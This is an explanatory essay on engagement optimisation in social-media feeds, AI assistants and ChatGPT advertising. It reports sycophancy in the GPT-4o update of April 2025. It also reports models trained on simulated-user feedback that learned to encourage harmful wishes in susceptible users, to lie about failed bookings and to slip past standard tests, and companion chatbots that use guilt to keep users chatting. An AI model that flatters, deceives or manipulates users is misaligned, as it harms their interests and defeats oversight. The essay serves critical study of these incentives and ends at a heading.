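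A newer audit suggests that the gap comes from the ranking rather than from the accounts people follow. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users which values mattered to them, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model label the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the ranking tended to promote posts that expressed other values, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the ranking slightly matched Republicans' values.

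Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead Twitter's feed to show people posts that conflict with their values. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. Twitter's published weights had given a reply the same weight as 27 likes, so arguing with a post could bring up more like it. The explanation is plausible, but the data on individual behaviour include only about 65 replies, and the researchers say it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

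### Facebook's test of mood

The most famous experiment on mood also found the smallest effect. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook hid some posts containing a positive word from one group and some containing a negative word from another. Each such post had between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

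The researchers then counted emotional words in people's own posts. When people saw fewer positive posts, their positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and their negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, their negative words fell and their positive words rose. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which only an enormous sample could detect. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group past fewer than one in a hundred others.

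The Facebook experiment showed that the feed affected what people wrote, but the researchers didn't ask anyone how they felt. They concluded that emotions spread through Facebook, though tact could also explain the results, since someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post. The researchers argue that people weren't simply imitating what they read, because hiding negative posts also made people write more positive words, but tact would have the same effect. Piccardi and colleagues asked people directly how they felt, so their results are better evidence about mood.

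The public reacted more to the study's ethics than to the size of its effect. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the main objections were that people had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study. The researchers had argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its review rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

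In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He still found it "a matter of concern" that the company may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The paper on the experiment describes it as one of Facebook's continual tests of its ranking. The same objection would apply to the other tests, but critics had heard about this one because Facebook published it.

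The 2020 trials and both experiments on X used people who had agreed to take part, and such people may differ from other users. Asking for consent seems worth that limitation, but the platforms can still run more representative experiments on their users than anyone who asks permission first.

### Why the findings differ

Comparing what the experiments changed and what they measured resolves some of the disagreement. Effects on mood appeared and faded fastest. People felt angrier while using a feed with more hostile posts, but at the end of the week they didn't report having felt angrier overall. Views on current events changed over seven weeks on X, perhaps because many people have no settled opinion about a foreign president or a new criminal case. Party loyalty, which people may have held for decades, didn't change in the same experiment.

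The findings on dislike of the other party are harder to explain. Dislike changed within a week when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts, but not within seven weeks when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole ranking. X's ranking also added a lot of entertainment, and it probably increased the number of hostile posts by much less than Piccardi and colleagues' re-ranking reduced it. The first experiment also took place during an election campaign, and the second a year before one. Either difference could explain why the results differ, and nobody has yet tested them separately.

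Results also differ by platform, so a finding about one platform's algorithm doesn't necessarily apply to the others. YouTube's recommender has made partisan viewing more moderate in recent years, while Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts.

None of these studies shows a system changing opinions because doing so increases engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing more hostile posts didn't significantly increase how much people used X, liked posts or reposted. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than other political posts. A ranking model trained on those signals would have learned almost nothing from making its users dislike each other, even though its rankings could have that effect. More likely, the ranking promotes political posts because they generally attract engagement, and some of those posts are hostile.

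## How training on user approval affects AI assistants

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on whether people like their answers. An assistant composes those answers itself, whereas X's ranking can only choose among posts that people have already written.

An AI assistant starts as a language model, which has learned from a large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are the actions and a score for each answer is the reward.

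### How ratings become a score

People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. Raters, who may be paid workers, users or other AI models, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices:

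chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula that turns the scores of two answers into the chance that raters prefer one of them is the same as in the early click models, with the gap between the scores in place of the total Z. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that raters prefer A. If raters prefer A 90 percent of the time, training widens the gap to about 2.2. An answer gets the same score whether raters liked it because it was right or because it flattered them.

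Companies train assistants on a combination of several scores. OpenAI's cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The weights matter as much as they did in Facebook's feed. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.7. If approval has a weight of 0.25, the candid answer has the higher total, 0.875 to 0.775. If approval has a weight of 1, the flattering answer does, 1.3 to 1.1. In this example, any weight above 0.5 trains the assistant towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes answers less accurate or harms users' interests.

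Paid raters usually judge answers they will never act on. When users do the rating, the answer has just influenced the person judging it, as in a feed ranked by engagement. An assistant that talks a user into a bad idea can therefore get a thumbs-up for it.

An assistant can also influence a user in ways a feed cannot, by fitting its wording to their question, answering their objections and, if it has a memory feature, drawing on what they said last month. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the paid worker who will rate it. Training on paid ratings can therefore teach it only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's rating comes with a conversation that reveals a good deal about the user.

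### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind of training happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had already released several updates to the personality and helpfulness of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

The April update combined changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. It reported no test that removed only the thumbs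 signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding and conversation, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and launched the model anyway, a decision it later described as wrong.

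The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that, more seriously, the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

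OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testers more say, invite some users to try models early, and announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, though it will help less with flattery they never notice.

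### The part that usage figures played

OpenAI's post-mortem mentions "usage patterns" only in passing, as one thing the company's A/B tests measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give them a larger role in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and a handful reached the A/B test. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and more of them came back each day. By then the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT.

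User approval could therefore favour flattery at two stages, in the reward that trained the model and in the choice among finished models. That choice relied on the same kind of product experiment that had selected for habitual use on social media.

OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be literally true if the team talked about the problem but never recorded it as a formal finding.

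The rollback was also only partial. It restored a version from late March, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporting gives good reason to think that ChatGPT encouraged delusions in some of them. It can't show how many would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would fall ill in any month anyway.

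OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on much more user feedback than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The blogger ziyunli's post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices reportedly showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

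OpenAI told the *Times* that it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, and it describes its aim as "healthy engagement". In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the rest of the year looking for a way to raise it again without bringing back the old problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Turley told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

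When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, the model's remaining fans protested. Fortune (2026) estimated that 100,000 people were still using it every day. Their loyalty shows that they valued it, but not whether it was good for them.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

HH flattered everyone, which is partly why OpenAI caught the problem within days. A few months earlier, Williams and colleagues had used simulated users to show that feedback training can also produce a model that behaves badly only towards the people who reward it for doing so.

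They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It held short conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated them up or down. Training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle with each new version. They tried four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
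|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | The good time the user had after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

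The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew worse with more training.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in that setting the researchers made only some users susceptible. Background notes hinted that these people were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when susceptible users made up just 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could pick them out by other differences.

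A hypothetical example shows why training on user approval would favor a model that encourages only susceptible users. In this example, 2 percent of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of caution 20 percent of the time. Other users approve of encouragement 10 percent of the time and of caution 80 percent of the time. A model that cautions everyone earns an average approval of 78.8 percent, and one that encourages everyone earns 11.6 percent. A model that encourages the susceptible users and cautions the rest earns 80.2 percent. An auditor who tested this last model with 100 random users would have a 13 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

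Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about its success but steered people away from booking more often.

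When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice there as good for the user. Although this looks like intent in the sense used for recommenders, they do not conclude that it is, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers in the chosen settings, and concede that the feedback in the advice setting is unrealistic. The results also held for Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the model any more harmful. The experiment is good evidence that a simple training method will teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if their feedback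 rewards it, but it doesn't measure how many real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues point to a study with human raters by Wen and colleagues from the same year. Training on the raters' feedback taught a model to mislead them about factual and coding questions, so at least the milder form of the problem doesn't depend on simulated users.

GPT-4o was a later and much larger example, though of general flattery rather than targeting. In its accounts, OpenAI didn't say whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

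### Why no version of the user is a neutral judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that measuring approval better, for example by asking people later, when the flattery has worn off, would not solve these problems. If a system can change how a person judges it, its designers still have to decide which version of the person should do the judging, and they can't settle that mathematically.

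They write the reward for an action as R_θ(action), where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, moods and preferences. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates the idea and would score being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who would score each further one at +100. For simplicity, let leaving him alone score 0.

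Suppose the system shows Bob ten conspiracy theories in a row. If his judgement at each moment counts, the first scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, for a total of 800, so converting him is the best policy. If only the final Bob's judgement counts, the total is 1,000, and converting him would be worthwhile even if the system could act only once. If only the original Bob's judgement counts, the total is −1,000, so the system leaves him alone.

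Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning optimize for the preferences users have at each moment, since each click reflects what the person wants at the time. They liken the usual way of training assistants to optimizing for the preferences users end up with, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. This training is also close to a myopic objective, since a rating covers one answer and not its effects over the following months.

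Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if Bob had instead dreaded piano lessons at first and come to love them, the numbers could be the same, and many people would side with the later Bob. Trusting the original judgement can also go wrong. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant that serves this wish would push him into a life that makes him miserable, and would keep him there after he had stopped wanting it.

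The researchers compare eight objectives, including the "natural shift" that an earlier study had used for recommenders, and find faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. The strictest one allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to having no AI system, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

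The argument is convincing about incentives but gives little indication of how much influence a real assistant would learn to exert. It also doesn't imply that every choice about whose preferences to count is equally bad. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Still, a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings has chosen to count the preferences of the person who has just read the answer.

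### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy was and then tested its effects on 2,405 people. Simulations and arguments can't show whether sycophancy has such effects.

Researchers put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Two thousand of these came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the writers 51 percent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The main finding was that models affirmed people 49 percent more often than humans did. That figure seems to be a gap in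 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero.

The flattery often sounded neutral. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a question from someone who had lied to their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

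In two of the experiments, people imagined being at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as commercial models do and another to disagree. These are the differences between the flattering and critical replies, on seven-point scales:

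| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, but still clear, when people discussed their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, half of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read critical ones.

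Some obvious remedies did not reduce the influence of the replies. A machine-like tone influenced people's judgements no less than a warm, human-like one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble, because every reply either supported people or criticised them. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The experiments also measured what Americans said they would do straight after one conversation, and we don't know how many later apologised. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old models, so the rates of flattery may no longer hold, though the effects on readers probably don't depend on which model wrote the replies.

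People rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 to 15 percent higher. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again, by 13 percent in both the live chat and one of the imagined quarrels. HH had the same advantages in OpenAI's A/B test. According to Stanford University, participants also judged the flattering and critical chatbots to be equally objective. Long-term satisfaction surveys would therefore be a weak defence against this flattery, because people who believe they got an honest opinion have no reason to regret using the chatbot.

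### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. They mostly earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what such apps do when a user tries to leave.

In logs from three chatbots, between 11 and 23 percent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in long conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two people classified each app's reply. On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as guilt or a hint that there was more to say. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish,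 which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used no such tactic in 200 attempts. Across all six apps, the rate was 31 percent.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at once by clicking a button:

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
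|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic drew more messages than a polite goodbye, but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why. Curiosity explained why the hint worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages. In 250 conversations where people had written again after one of the tactics, three quarters of them repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite, but all of their messages would count as engagement in a log.

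Staying a minute longer is not the same as dependence, and the experiment didn't track participants afterward. It also doesn't show where the apps' tactics came from. A company may have trained its model to prolong conversations or instructed it to, or the model may have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction without anyone intending it. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, an effect that a short test measuring minutes of use would miss.

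### Whether chatbots make people dependent

Dependence takes longer to study. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used it daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a lifelike voice did not make people more attached, although OpenAI's staff had worried that it would. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

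That last finding is an association, because the participants decided how much to use ChatGPT. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened without one. The researchers are accordingly cautious in their MIT Media Lab summary, where they write that the behaviour of both the model and the user can influence the outcome. A trial that paid a random half of heavy users to cut back, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone apps, would separate the two explanations.

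OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it in a given week, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, this would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate is based on signs of attachment in conversations, and doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the attachment or that anyone was harmed.

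### What OpenAI says it optimises and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people finish what they came to do. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback since the April update. It had started reminding people to take breaks during long sessions and was working with doctors on ways to grade difficult conversations. It also planned to make ChatGPT help people think through a decision, such as whether to leave a partner, instead of deciding for them.

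The same post says that OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. This is a better target than minutes spent, because someone who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success. But return visits were among the measures that had favoured HH, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to come back. OpenAI therefore has to be willing to act on the promised sycophancy tests even when they conflict with the usage figures. In April 2025, it had put usage figures ahead of its testers' concerns.

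Outsiders with access to a model can check part of this by describing the same quarrels to each new version and counting how often it takes the user's side, as Cheng and colleagues did. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Asking a fixed list of questions from new accounts works less well for an assistant that remembers its users, and could entirely miss targeted behaviour like that in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

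People outside OpenAI cannot see the weights on its reward signals or the results of its A/B tests. In its two accounts of the April update, OpenAI did not report how much more often people returned to HH than to the versions it beat, a figure that would show how effective flattery was at bringing users back.

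## How advertising entered AI assistants

ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI chose the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because people came back to it more often. A free user who came back cost OpenAI money and earned it nothing unless they later subscribed. On February 9, 2026, the company began showing ads to some American adults. Fortune (2026) reported that many people in technology had long thought ads were inevitable because the best models are so expensive to run.

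OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the original terms. Ads appeared below ChatGPT's answers with a "sponsored" label. Only users of the free version and Go, the cheapest subscription, saw them, and free users could turn them off in return for fewer daily messages. OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. It did not show ads to users it believed were under 18 or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

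### From paying for views to paying for purchases

Over the next eight months, OpenAI added most of what web advertising had developed since the 1990s, in much the same order:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 9 | US test begins, with advertisers paying per thousand views |
| By May 5 | Advertisers can report purchases back to OpenAI |
| May 5 | Advertisers can pay per click and buy ads without a salesperson |
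| Between May 5 and August 31 | Campaigns can aim for purchases and other outcomes |
| August 31 | Ad revenue has reached a rate of $1 billion a year |
| September 16 | OpenAI announces a test of Sponsored Agents |
| October 5 | More ways to report purchases, and plans for regional experiments |
| October 21 | More than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns |

OpenAI hasn't given an exact date for introducing campaigns that aim for purchases, but its announcements place it between May 5 and August 31, 2026. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), published on May 5, OpenAI still expected to let advertisers bid for such outcomes "over time". By August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), pay-per-click and outcome-based bidding together made up most campaigns. The combined figure doesn't show how common outcome-based bidding was.

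The same steps took roughly two decades on the web. OpenAI could move faster because the tools already existed and advertisers knew what they wanted. Better measurement was among their most frequent requests during the test. OpenAI offered them a tracking pixel like Facebook's and the Conversions API, which lets shops send their sales records directly. By the end of August it was working with more than 50 technology and measurement companies, many of which already did the same job for other platforms.

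The business was still small compared with search advertising. A rate of $1 billion a year is about $250 million a quarter, while Google's own sites alone brought in $1.63 billion in the third quarter of 2006. But it was growing quickly. The advertising company WPP Media, cited by Axios (2026), calls generative AI search ads the fastest-growing ad format in history.

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that 100,000 advertisers now use the platform, up from 20,000 in late August. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives 100,000 as the number that have run campaigns since February, which includes any that advertised once and left.

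### Whether the ads cause purchases

Most of the published results don't show whether the ads caused the sales. OpenAI's August announcement mentions an online shop that traced sales to its ads worth three times what it spent on them over 28 days. Suppose the shop spent $1,000 and traced $3,000 of sales to the ads. If 70 percent of those sales would have happened anyway, the ads caused only $900 of sales and the shop lost money on them.

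The October announcement included similar figures. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each customer credited to ChatGPT than its average for paid search. Both the ChatGPT and paid search figures can include customers who would have joined without seeing an ad, a problem eBay found with its own search ads.

OpenAI also said it was working with three measurement companies to "explore" regional experiments, in which an advertiser runs ads in some regions but not others and compares total sales. eBay tested its Google ads this way, and the method doesn't require tracing individual customers. One of the companies, WorkMagic, reported a statistically significant lift for a wellness brand called Dose, with 67 percent of the extra purchases coming from new customers. This is better evidence than the other results because it concerns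 purchases the ads added. But Dose is a single brand picked for an announcement, and a statistically significant lift can still be too small to pay for the ads.

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

In October OpenAI published technical details of its ad system, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises. Suppose someone is planning a first camping trip with two small children. They mention early on that they'll travel by train, and several messages later they ask what kind of tent to get.

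The software first turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers called embeddings, then uses them to find ads that roughly match. X's feed builds its shortlist of posts in much the same way.

A language model trained for the purpose then reads the conversation and selects candidate ads. This step differs most from older search advertising. A search for "tent" doesn't show whether someone is travelling by train, but a model that processes the whole conversation can infer that a heavy tent would be a bad match. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as interpreting what a person wants over several turns. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant, but these hints don't guarantee placement.

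Separate checks then assess whether each candidate ad is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely people are to respond. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, spread out each campaign's budget and remove duplicates. An auction tool, not the language model, decides which ad appears and what it costs. A last check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. If the ad passes, it appears under the answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

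OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a common auction of this type, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the highest product wins. The winner pays just enough to have beaten the runner-up:

price = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance / winner's relevance

Suppose a maker of heavy family tents bids $4 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.5, while a maker of light tents bids $3 and its ad has a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives 2.0 for the heavy tent and 2.4 for the light one, so the light tent wins despite the lower bid, and its maker pays 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 a click. If the light tent's ad had a relevance of 1.0, its maker would pay $2.00. Advertisers therefore save money by writing ads that fit the conversation. The bids are realistic, since OpenAI recommends starting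 with a maximum of $3 to $5 a click, but the relevance scores are invented.

An advertiser can ask the system to optimize for views, clicks or conversions such as purchases. One type of conversion campaign still charges per click, but OpenAI tries to find people who will go on to buy. If our camper and a student writing an essay on the history of tents are equally likely to click, a click campaign treats them alike, while a purchase campaign favors the camper.

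The camper was already going to buy a tent, though not necessarily that one. A conversation shows what someone is about to do much better than a two-word search does. This helps advertisers find likely buyers, but it also makes it harder to tell from sales records alone whether an ad changed anyone's mind.

### What the separation from answers prevents

OpenAI's main promise is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It says its ad services, models and code are separate from those that generate replies. If OpenAI runs the system as it describes, a tent maker's bid never reaches the model that answers a camper's question, so the tent maker can't pay for a recommendation in the answer. It can't read the conversation either, because advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. The separation also keeps a fault in the ad system from delaying the answer.

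Outsiders could test part of this promise. They could ask the same shopping questions from free accounts with ads on and with ads off, both before and after a brand starts advertising. If the brand appeared in more answers after it started advertising, but only in the accounts with ads on, that would suggest that advertising was influencing the answers.

Such a test would miss a less direct influence. In the formula for ad revenue used at LinkedIn, the first term is the number of sessions, and an assistant's answers affect that number. Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of ChatGPT, each in a million conversations. The first usually settles a question in two replies. The second ends each reply by offering to do something more, so conversations average three replies. If one reply in ten carries an ad and each ad earns 2 cents, the first version earns $4,000 and the second $6,000. If the company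 kept the version that earned more, advertising would have influenced the answers even though neither model had any information about advertising. Accounts without ads would get the same chattier model.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model this way, and the company says that time spent isn't its main measure of success. But ads give it a new reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports ad revenue goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. At the end of August, ads were earning about $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. Even if everyone on Earth used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI would need to earn about $12 a year per person to reach $100 billion.

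Some of that growth could come from higher prices or from countries where ads have just arrived. Longer conversations may not be worth much yet. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI has brought in two advertising technology companies because some of its ad space is empty. While that lasts, the extra reply in the example might earn nothing. The pressure to lengthen conversations would grow once advertisers were competing for every space. OpenAI is also looking for revenue that doesn't require more conversation, and MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test that puts several advertisers in one space.

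Choosing which topics can carry ads creates a similar incentive. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about mental health, which protects people from badly timed ads. But this also means an hour spent on someone's anxiety earns no ad revenue, while an hour spent on their kitchen renovation can earn a good deal. A company that judged new models by revenue per conversation could end up with an assistant that is better at helping with renovations than with anxiety.

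OpenAI has given only weak evidence that ads have done no harm. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no numbers. People may leave an ad alone because they find it useful or because they've stopped noticing it. Google's long experiments on ads blindness could distinguish these two reasons, and the same design would show whether months of ads change how people use the assistant itself.

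### What other companies have decided

Two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune. It needed them less because it already sold ads alongside the AI-written answers in its search engine. Microsoft had put ads in its chatbot, now called Copilot, as early as 2023.

Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking trails may later see ads for boots in their feed. An assistant can therefore be worth a lot to advertisers without showing any ads itself, and a rule that keeps ads out of its answers doesn't affect this use.

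Anthropic, which sells subscriptions and business services, announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It argued mainly that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. Anthropic had an interest in criticising a rival's new source of income. Any company with subscribers also wants them to return, but a subscriber who gets an answer in one message pays the same as one who needs ten, and costs less to serve.

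Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. A paid suggestion inside an answer removes the separation between ads and answers that OpenAI's promise depends on.

### What happens when a model is told to sell

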